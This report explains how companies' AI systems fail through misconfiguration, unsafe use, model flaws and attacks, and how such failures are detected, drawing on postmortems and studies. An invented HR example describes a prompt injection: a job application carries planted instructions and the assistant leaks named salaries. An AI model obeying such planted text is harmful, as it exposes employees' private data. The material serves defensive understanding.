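# Misconfigured AI and unsafe use in companies: the kinds of failure and how they are detected

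## The parts of a company's AI system and what can go wrong with each

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, search internal documents, write software and carry out office tasks. Each system contains a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Most companies do not build the model themselves. Microsoft describes the usual application as a combination of off-the-shelf models, tools and business data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of the systems it studied ran on ready-made models steered by written instructions, without retraining. The company that uses the system is called the deployer, and the company that makes the model is called the provider.

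Two kinds of failure can arise without an attacker, even when the model works as its provider designed it. A misconfiguration is a setting, permission, instruction or default that makes an AI system behave in a way its owner did not intend, though the model is unchanged. An unsafe interaction is an exchange between a person and an AI system that causes harm through the person's input, the system's output or how someone uses that output.

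### One request through a company assistant

When an employee asks the company's assistant how many days of parental leave remain, the request passes through settings controlled by the model provider, the assistant's vendor, the company's administrator and the employee. Who controls each setting depends on what the company bought. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes between a company buying a finished application, a platform for building its own, and bare computing infrastructure.

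The employee words the question, chooses any files to attach, and often controls a few settings. In Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office software, one button determines whether answers may draw on the user's work data. With the button off, the assistant cannot access the leave records, and a general answer about parental leave may sound as confident as a correct one. The administrator controls who can sign in and from which devices.

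Software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer or provider places before every conversation. It might tell the model to answer only personnel questions and to cite the staff handbook. In a finished application, the vendor's developers write the system prompt; on a platform or bare infrastructure, CoSAI holds the customer responsible for it. Some model providers also add safety instructions. All of this reaches the model as text, so a system prompt can influence the model's answers but can't prevent access to a file. Microsoft (2026) lists relying on prompts instead of hard access limits as a common mistake in setting up AI agents.

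The next part is retrieval, which looks up company documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Copilot searches emails, chats and files, and Microsoft limits the search to what the signed-in user already has permission to open. This limit depends on the file permissions that administrators and document owners choose, perhaps long before the company has an assistant. If someone has shared the payroll file with all staff, the assistant may quote it to any of them, even though the limit is working as designed.

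The vendor sends the assembled text to a server that runs a model. The deployer often has little control over which model is used, and may not see which one was. Microsoft, for example, notes that Copilot Chat may use multiple models to generate one response. A company that calls a model directly has more control, because it names the model in each request. With Anthropic's models, it can also turn on a fallback that reruns a refused request on a different model.

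The model now generates its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. A maximum token count cuts off the output at a fixed length. An effort setting, as Anthropic defines it, controls how many tokens the model uses for a response, which trades thoroughness against cost. The employee can choose the effort level in Anthropic's chat application, while the developer chooses it in a custom application. Temperature, an older setting, controls how random the choice of each token is, but recent Anthropic models accept only the default value.

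Switching to a newer model can change default settings even when the deployer changes nothing else. According to Anthropic's guide for moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, requests that leave out the "thinking" setting ran without hidden reasoning on the older model but run with it on the newer one. The maximum token count covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, so a limit that used to be ample can now cut an answer short, possibly without an error message. By contrast, a request that turns thinking off and asks for the highest effort fails immediately with an error, so a developer will notice it the same day.

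A content filter, also called a guardrail, is a program or model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks some of them. Filters may check both what goes into the model and what comes out. After Copilot's model produces a response, the software runs what Microsoft describes as responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews before the user sees anything. Vendors decide which controls to make available, and administrators set them. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for content filtering and makes the deploying organisation responsible for carrying it out.

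If the employee also asks the assistant to book the leave, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The surrounding software executes it in the personnel system and passes the result back to the model. An AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, a database or email is called an agent. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and whether it works under its own account or the employee's. These choices should follow the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. A leave-booking agent needs to read one leave balance and file one request, but it doesn't need to approve requests or open the payroll.

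Another setting is how often a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. CoSAI grades agents on six levels, from L0, where they only supply information, to L5, where they act across several domains and people review the results afterwards. As the level rises, the framework shifts accountability from the user towards the developer and the vendor of the agent software.

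The answer reaches the employee, who can check it against the handbook or act on it. Company policy and training are the only controls left at this point. Copilot also keeps a record of the exchange in the user's chat history, which the user can delete. For an agent, the more useful record is a trace, which lists its inputs, model calls, tool calls and results in order. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies the entry for a single model call but still has the status "Development". The deployer's developers choose what to log, and a poor choice becomes apparent only after an incident. Microsoft considers a log useless for an investigation if it holds the model's replies without the tool calls and permissions behind them.

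### Misconfiguration, unsafe interaction, model flaw and attack

A flaw in the model is a fault that remains when every setting is right and every user is careful. A familiar example is hallucination, in which the model produces a fluent but false statement. A deployer can often contain the damage from such a flaw, for instance by checking an answer against a document, but cannot remove the flaw itself. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen failures into those of reasoning, those of input and context, and those of the surrounding system, and concludes that all of them are system failures and not model failures. The classification does not support so broad a conclusion, because it places hallucination and self-contradiction inside the model, "even when the prompt is correct".

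An attack differs from the other failures in intent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an adversary's deliberate act. An overly wide permission is the same weakness whether a curious colleague finds it by accident or an outsider searches for it. It helps to ask which change would have prevented the harm: a different setting, a different action by the user, a better model, or the absence of an adversary.

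Often the answer is more than one of these. Take an invented company whose personnel department runs an assistant for staff and job applicants.

- An officer uploads the salary spreadsheet so that the assistant can check a formula. This is an unsafe interaction.
- An administrator had earlier set the assistant to keep uploaded files and draw on them for every later user. This is a misconfiguration.
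- The system prompt forbids the disclosure of individual pay. A manager asks what designers typically earn, and the model lists five people by name anyway. This is a model flaw.
- An outsider applies for a job with a document that contains text posing as instructions. The assistant follows that text and includes the list in its reply. This is an attack.

Although the example is invented, Microsoft warns that anyone who can talk to certain shared agents may receive answers based on the agent's full access unless guardrails are in place, and that files one user shares with such an agent may appear in responses to others. The four causes were not equally important. Without the administrator's setting, neither the manager nor the outsider could have obtained the spreadsheet, whereas a model that followed instructions more reliably would only have made the leak less likely. Fixing one route also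 does not close another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against leaks of memorised training data does not restrict retrieval with overly broad access, and that access rules on retrieval do not protect secrets written into the system prompt.

CoSAI's framework assigns accountability for a similar leak, in which an attacker gets past a customer chatbot's filters and obtains personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's known weakness to this kind of manipulation, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could reach and responding to the incident. CoSAI's principle is that each component should have exactly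 one accountable party, but its table marks retrieved documents, the component through which the invented salaries leaked, as "shared" when a company builds on a platform. The framework sets no penalties, leaving those to contracts and the law.

### What the company stands to lose

The main harms to a company that deploys AI include interrupted operations and disclosure of data. An agent may delete records or open hundreds of support tickets by mistake, and a routine upgrade can break the software around a model. For example, Anthropic warns that programs that expect the first part of a reply to be text will fail on Claude Opus 5, where a reasoning block may come first. Data may be disclosed to colleagues without clearance, to customers or to an outside AI service. Disclosure is hard to undo because people can't be made to forget what they have read, such as a colleague's salary.

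The last kind of harm is legal or reputational, as when a Canadian court held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong account of a fare policy. One harm can lead to another. A leak may force the company to shut the assistant down while it investigates, and the company may then find that nobody can establish who authorised the access.

### Signals and detectors

In a silent failure, every automatic indicator still looks normal. Vinay gives the example of cost-saving measures, such as shortening inputs or switching to weaker models, that lower accuracy without triggering an alert, so users notice the decline before monitoring detects it. To catch such failures, a deployer has to look for a signal that ordinary uptime monitoring does not collect.

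The basic tool for checking answer quality is an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks run on a system to measure how well it performs. A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first, so that faults show before the change reaches everyone. A configuration scan checks permissions by automatically comparing a system's settings with a list of rules. Vendors sell this as "AI security posture management". A seeded test checks that a protection works in practice by planting a harmless marked document or request and tracking what happens to it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for confidential data leaving approved places and gives a warning or blocks the transfer. It matters most for shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the company's approval or knowledge.

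Three figures describe how well a detector sorts good cases from bad. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Because bad cases are usually rare, precision can be low even when the other two figures look excellent.

Many deployers lack the data they need to detect failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners reported that they lacked reference answers for judging outputs, that logs were scattered over many systems, and that staff took some questions to personal accounts the company cannot see. These accounts do not measure any detector's performance, but each obstacle removes a signal that some detector needs. Human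 evaluation fills part of the gap, and 74% of the production agents that Pan and colleagues studied depend mainly on it.

The table below pairs each kind of failure with the signal it leaves and the detector that could read it.

| Failure | Signal it leaves | Detector that could read it |
|---|---|---|
| A serving fault or generation setting makes answers worse | Lower scores on fixed tasks, answers cut short, user complaints | Evaluation, canary release |
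| An assistant can reach data it should not | A permission wider than the rule allows, or a planted document that turns up in an answer | Configuration scan, seeded test |
| An agent has more authority than its task needs | A broad role, or permissions that the agent never uses | Configuration scan, regular access review |
| An agent takes a harmful action | A tool call outside the task, or an unexpected change in a connected system | Check of the trace, alert on high-impact actions |
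| A chatbot misleads a customer | An answer that conflicts with company policy, a complaint | Content filter that compares answers with policy documents, human review of samples |
| A customer steers a chatbot off its purpose | Unusual requests, answers on forbidden subjects | Content filter on prompts and answers |
| Staff put secrets into an AI tool | Confidential text in a prompt or upload | DLP |
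| Staff use shadow AI | Network traffic to AI services, unexplained subscriptions | Network monitoring, review of spending |
| Staff trust a false answer | Often none in the AI system; an error in the finished work | Human review of the work against its sources |

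## Settings that make a sound model give bad answers

A model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which stay fixed once the provider releases the model. The answers also depend on the text the application sends, the server software, and sampling, the step that picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. A wrong setting in any of these can make the answers worse even though the model's name and version number stay the same.

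Anthropic has published two postmortems, the reports engineers write after a failure, that together describe six faults. In all six, users got worse answers even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Some of the faults were misconfigurations in the strict sense, and others were programming errors exposed by a change of settings.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults that overlapped in time.

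The earliest error concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing a group of servers for contexts of up to one million tokens. On 5 August, some short requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to these servers by mistake, and the answers got worse. The postmortem does not explain why servers configured for long contexts handle short ones badly. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

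The share of requests misrouted understates how many users were affected. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the server that had handled the previous one, so one programmer could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was far rarer for companies that bought the same model through a cloud platform. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. The rollout on Bedrock was still incomplete when the postmortem came out.

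On 25 August Anthropic engineers deployed a misconfiguration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the cause and rolled the change back. Anthropic has not published what share of requests the corruption affected.

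*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, quotes a public status notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours from 25 August, and blamed an update of the software that runs the model. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. A provider that receives such complaints every week has reason to discount them, which makes real faults harder to spot.

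As part of the repair, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test can detect Thai script in an English answer, but the remaining fault did not produce unexpected characters.

### Sampling, and the fault that dropped the likeliest token

Suppose an assistant is answering a question about holiday and has written "Staff may carry over up to". The handbook in its input gives the limit as five days. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. For simplicity, this example has only four possible tokens, and the numbers are invented.

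| Next token | Model's probability | After top-p, p = 0.99 | After top-k, k = 2 | After top-k, k = 2, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five | 70% | 70.4% | 77.8% | 0% |
| ten | 20% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 67.8% |
| six | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 32.2% |
| purple | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the software drew from the raw probabilities, it would write "purple" once in two hundred answers. Two common settings prevent this. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.99, it keeps "five", "ten" and "six", which together reach 99.5%, and excludes "purple". Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so with k at 2, only "five" and "ten" remain. In both cases the software then divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again (for "five" under top-k, 70 / 90 = 77.8%), and draws one token at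 random.

Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999. To apply the threshold, a server must first find the most probable tokens, which is slow when a large model runs across dozens of chips. The engineers therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the leading tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least likely ones. A bug sometimes made it drop the most probable token. As the last column of the table shows, when "five" is dropped, the shortlist moves down to "ten" and "six", so the right answer can't appear. About two times in three, the employee then reads that staff may carry over up to ten days, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one.

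A workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug in the top-k operation for months. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally vanished when the temperature was zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They traced this to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPU, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed, as its default setting allowed. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) when they deployed a rewrite that handled the rounding properly. Removing it exposed the top-k bug.

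The errors that followed were hard to reproduce, and the same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. They occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server computes together). They could also change depending on which operations ran before, and even on whether an engineer had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. It rolled the change back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the pattern, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although nobody had managed to reproduce the bug on that model. It then switched to an exact top-k operation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The share of requests affected by this bug is also unpublished.

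Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and deploys it to a small canary group. None of this caught the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades only the final answer may still mark that answer correct. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly unreported ones, which kept them from the examples they needed. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

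Pre-release testing could hardly have revealed that jump, because it depended on which live requests reached which servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the problem to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork, and a related toolkit for building agents, but not companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic gives dates for each change but not the share of traffic it affected.

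The first change was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog box told users about the change, but they soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could return to high effort with one command, and Anthropic made the setting more prominent with a notice at startup and a selector on the screen, yet most people kept the medium default. On 7 April Anthropic restored the high default, and it gave the newer Opus 4.7 a still higher one. Anthropic's tests had shown the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much it would matter to users.

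The second change failed because of a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for previous edits are available at each step. To save time and money, the server also caches text it has already processed, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break must then wait and pay for the model to process the whole conversation again. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to shorten such conversations by deleting old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every subsequent turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was working on a task, Claude Code deleted even the reasoning for that task.

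The agent kept working with less and less record of its own reasons. Users said it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because of the constant deletions, the stored text also no longer matched the conversation, so the server had to process the conversation afresh each time. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage allowances ran out too fast. It fixed the error on 10 April, after 15 days.

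Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the fault in this code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which quick tests never reach. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later tested its own AI reviewer on the faulty code, with access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

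The last change was a word limit, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations the team had chosen. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. Scores on one evaluation were 3% lower with the word limit, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Coding agents write text between tool calls partly to work out the next step, which may be why the limit affected the quality of code, but the postmortem does not test this explanation.

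InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports the result as a 3% drop in overall quality, which a single evaluation cannot show. The article also relays a Reddit user's report that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the withdrawal. It treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's experience with a home-made script is weak support.

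Each change affected a different group of users at a different time. Someone who kept the default effort setting and often returned to old sessions had two faults at once between 26 March and 7 April. Someone who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions might have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its staff reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

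It has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. The evaluations it promised in September 2025 covered the servers. They may have helped it establish quickly that the servers were sound this time, but they were unlikely to catch faults in an application running on those servers.

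InfoQ reports that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, found measurable signs of the decline in the files of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls. Claude had become more likely to edit code without reading it first, and its reasoning had become shallower. The audit can't show how much each of the three causes contributed, and the postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. But it shows that a customer who keeps session records can detect a change in an agent's behaviour without access to the provider's servers.

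Customers made two further complaints, according to InfoQ. One was that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, so a company that chose the product because of those results was no longer using the configuration that had been tested. The other was that Claude Code sends some tasks to the smaller, cheaper Haiku model, and users can see this only in a detailed log. A programmer working interactively can correct a weak answer, but in an automated process the error may surface several tasks later.

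In both postmortems, a company describes its own failures, and outsiders can check only parts of what it says. Anthropic says in the April document that it never intentionally degrades its models, but the lower default effort was at least an intentional trade of quality for speed. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the company has also admitted to hiding research limits on its model Fable 5 in June 2026. A deployer therefore has reason to measure quality for itself.

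### The same settings in systems that companies run themselves

A company can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the provider makes public, and run it on its own machines. It then needs an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text. The company also becomes responsible for the settings that Anthropic's engineers manage in the cases above, and many of these have defaults that the company never sees.

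*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much the engine that runs a model affects its results. The study ran five open models on five popular engines and on a reference program, with the same weights, prompts, numerical precision and type of chip, and with the temperature at zero. The widest gap was on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

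Two of Ollama's defaults accounted for much of the difference. One is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. It can stop a model from repeating itself endlessly, but a worked calculation has to repeat its numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the model's score by 11.67 points. The other default adds a marker for the start of the text, even though the researchers had set Ollama to leave their prompts unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. Together the two gains exceed the whole gap of 16.6 points, so they can't be independent. They also vary by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the marker mattered more than the penalty (8.34 points against 1.67), while it made no difference to Qwen3 4B, whose prompt format doesn't use one.

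After correcting these defaults, Pape and colleagues still found smaller differences between engines, caused by how each one rounds and orders its arithmetic, and no engine was consistently best. Their models were fairly small (4 to 30 billion weights), and they sent one request at a time, whereas a busy company server handles many at once. The test therefore shows that a default can do serious damage, but it doesn't measure how much damage a typical company suffers.

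Settings that suited one model may also handicap its successor. On *MetroLLM-Bench*, a test for models that run information kiosks in public transport, the newer Qwen3.8-27B at first scored 3.60 points lower than Qwen3.5-27B. Both models were limited to 4,096 output tokens and ran at temperature zero. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the gap to 1.88 points, and also using the vendor's recommended sampling settings for both models reduced it to 0.07. With each model at its own best settings, the newer one trailed by 0.88 points, and *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) attributes roughly 2.7 points of the original gap to configuration. A company that had changed only the model's name in its configuration would have concluded that the upgrade was a mistake.

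A setting can change which answers are right while barely changing the average score. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, put 3,380 test questions to one model and varied its serving settings one by one. Storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision, which saves memory, changed overall accuracy by only 0.13 points, but 3.36% of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Sending the same requests in a different order, with no setting changed, switched 1.72%. In a comparison with a single earlier run, 63 answers had become right and 61 wrong, so the average barely changed, but a company whose most common question was among the 61 would now get a wrong answer to it. The model was small, with 4 billion weights, and the size of the effect may differ for others.

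When a company rents an open model from a hosting provider, the provider also chooses some of these settings. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got noticeably different scores on a mathematics contest depending on who hosted it. The scores alone don't show which setting was responsible. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* advises customers to consider running their own evaluations and supplies the programs to do so.

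### How often configuration is to blame

Controlled tests show what a bad setting can do, but not how often bad settings cause failures in practice. The closest evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers publish open-source code and users report problems.

In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs in five engines by hand. Some bugs had more than one cause, and of the 1,053 causes they counted, 242 (23%) were configuration problems. In the largest group, with 105 cases, the engine mishandled a setting or combination of settings. Another 65 cases arose because the engine was not properly adapted to the model, and 17 involved mismatched numerical precision. In one of the 17, a user converted a model at one precision and ran it on an engine set to another, and the output was wrong.

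Most of these bugs were easy to notice. Of the symptoms that Liu and colleagues linked to configuration, 153 were crashes and only 26 were unexpected output. A crash interrupts a company's work, but it doesn't give a customer a false answer.

Liu and colleagues removed reports in which the user had misunderstood or misused the engine. The 23% therefore covers engines that mishandle their settings, including legitimate settings, and does not measure how often deployers choose bad ones. The sample also stops at 1 December 2024 and contains only problems the developers had closed.

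*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, had reported on GitHub. It attributed 25.4% of them to the way users configured or used the software, and 45.7% to the environment the software ran in, such as incompatible library versions or too little memory.

In this sample, wrong settings caused 72 crashes and 63 of the 239 failures in which the model kept running but produced bad output, such as garbled, repetitive or incomplete text. Only incompatible software caused more of these bad-output failures, with 67. Nearly half of the failures from wrong settings therefore left the system running, whereas roughly a tenth led to unexpected output in the engine study. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the contrast is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is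 that an engine can reject an unsupported combination of settings but cannot detect that a permitted value is wrong for the user's purpose.

Yu and colleagues' sample has limits. They searched for reports with words such as "error", "crash" and "unexpected", which favours failures that users recognised. Of the 705 cases, 449 come from Qwen, and 150 concern retraining models rather than everyday use. All the reports date from before 23 April 2025, and none cover commercial models. The proportions can also change quickly. Configuration and usage faults fell from 27.1% of reported failures for Llama 2 to 11.8% for Llama 3, which the researchers take as a sign that the newer model was easier to set up.

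Neither percentage is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many installations ran without trouble or gave bad answers that nobody reported. Unreported cases matter most for silent failures. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 silent failures that developers had resolved in two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang. It found that 25.5% of the causes lay in how the engine represented the model. This category includes programming errors as well as wrong parameters and wrong chat templates, which format a conversation for the model, so the share due to settings alone is unknown.

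In over 60% of the cases, developers searched for the cause by switching settings on and off, which works only once somebody suspects a fault. One error in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a test of everyday reasoning and triggered no warning. vLLM was applying the wrong limits to how far back in the text the model could look, and its developers spent months on other explanations before they found the error.

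## Detecting a fall in answer quality

When a model server crashes, the application receives an error code or nothing at all. Ordinary monitoring counts errors and times each reply, so it can raise an alarm within minutes. A server with the wrong repetition penalty still returns fluent English on time with a success code, so this monitoring doesn't detect the failure.

### What automatic alarms caught at Microsoft

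*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses all 156 severe incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform from April to June 2025 and assigns each to one of four causes.

| Cause | Incidents | Share of all | Most common forms within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates (26%), faulty machines (19%) |
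| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers (81%), invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Trouble during a rollout (33%) |

About eight incidents came from misconfigured deployment templates, which specify how to start a model on a group of machines. Together with the 25 model configuration failures, these incidents make up roughly a fifth of the total.

The team labelled 31 of the incidents a second time to test the labels. The two rounds agreed in about 90% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The labels are therefore consistent, but the shares also depend on the engineers' rule of choosing the cause mentioned first in the incident summary when there were several.

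Automatic monitoring detected 115 incidents, or 74%, before any customer reported them. It missed some failures on endpoints with little traffic, where a handful of failed requests may not reach a fixed alarm threshold. An endpoint is the address to which an application sends requests. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend thresholds that adapt to each endpoint's normal traffic.

The 74% can't be applied to falls in answer quality. The study's counts of error codes add up to 156, which means every incident produced an error. Even when a speech model generated malformed output, the fault was detected because the next program could not read it. The team left out less severe incidents to concentrate on those that hurt customers. This selection favours obvious failures, such as thousands of failed requests, which quickly become a severe incident. If a model gives everyone slightly worse answers,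 that may never be treated as an incident.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a very different result. Of 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and an independent researcher picked it by hand. It is also biased in the opposite direction from Microsoft's, because a fault that an alarm stops within minutes seldom ends up in court. Neither study can show what share of all failures is silent.

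Agents' tools can also fail silently. In one test in *SilentProbe* (2026), agents looking for certified pre-owned cars searched for "used" ones instead and got a plausible list with no error message.

### Checks before and after a release

The simplest check is a health probe, a small request that a program sends at short intervals to confirm that a reply arrives in time and without an error. When probes fail, software can restart the server or send traffic elsewhere. A probe can also check the reply for obviously damaged text. Liu and colleagues found that over 35% of the engine bugs they studied caused no crash, and they list five signs that can help reveal such bugs: wrongly encoded characters, incoherent text, inconsistent answers, abnormal length and repeated passages. A program can check for most of these without a correct answer to compare against.

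The most common kind of silent error is a drop in accuracy, where the text looks valid but the model scores lower on standard tests. Such drops made up 43.8% of the reported symptoms in the cases that Gu and colleagues collected. To catch one, a company needs to test the model on tasks with known answers.

Some mistakes are visible before the application runs. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, built a program that searches source code for nine bad practices, such as leaving the model version, the temperature or the reasoning effort unspecified. At least one of the nine occurred in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. On a sample of 381 files, the program had a precision of 91.3% and a true positive rate of 71.8%. It can detect a missing reasoning effort setting, but not whether a chosen value suits the task.

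Before a release, the team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and compares their pass rates. The test has to use the prompt, settings and software build that customers will have. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping one fixed set of tasks, so that results stay comparable over time, and adding a fresh set that reflects new kinds of requests. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changed, for example from an answer to a referral to a human. A change may be an improvement, so engineers mainly use the measure to choose which requests to read. The measure doesn't count cases where the old version gave the right figure and the new one gives a wrong figure, since both are answers, so the team must still check whether the answers are correct.

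A canary release comes next. The team should choose its requests at random and compare its results with the old version's over the same hours, so that a change in what customers ask affects both equally. Some faults take time to appear, such as the Claude Code error that arose only in sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a risky change stays under observation before it reaches everyone. A canary release is less likely to expose faults that depend on the load across the whole system.

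Continuous evaluation repeats the fixed tasks on the live system after release. The tasks must take the same route as customers' requests, because a test sent straight to a healthy server can't detect that the load balancer is sending customers to a faulty one. Continuous evaluation can catch changes that nobody regarded as a release, such as the routine load-balancing adjustment that worsened Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025.

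Fixed tasks never cover everything that customers ask, so a deployer can also draw a random sample of live answers and have another model grade them against written criteria. The grader makes mistakes, which can make a fall in quality look smaller than it is. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. If the true share of good answers falls from 70% to 67%, the measured pass rate falls from 69% to 66.9%, so the measured drop is nearly a third too small. The deployer also has to keep the grader's version fixed, because an update to the grader can look like a change in the system it grades.

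A grader that follows exact rules may still measure the wrong thing. The evaluation organisation METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected many code changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' judgement is not a perfect standard either, since they accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

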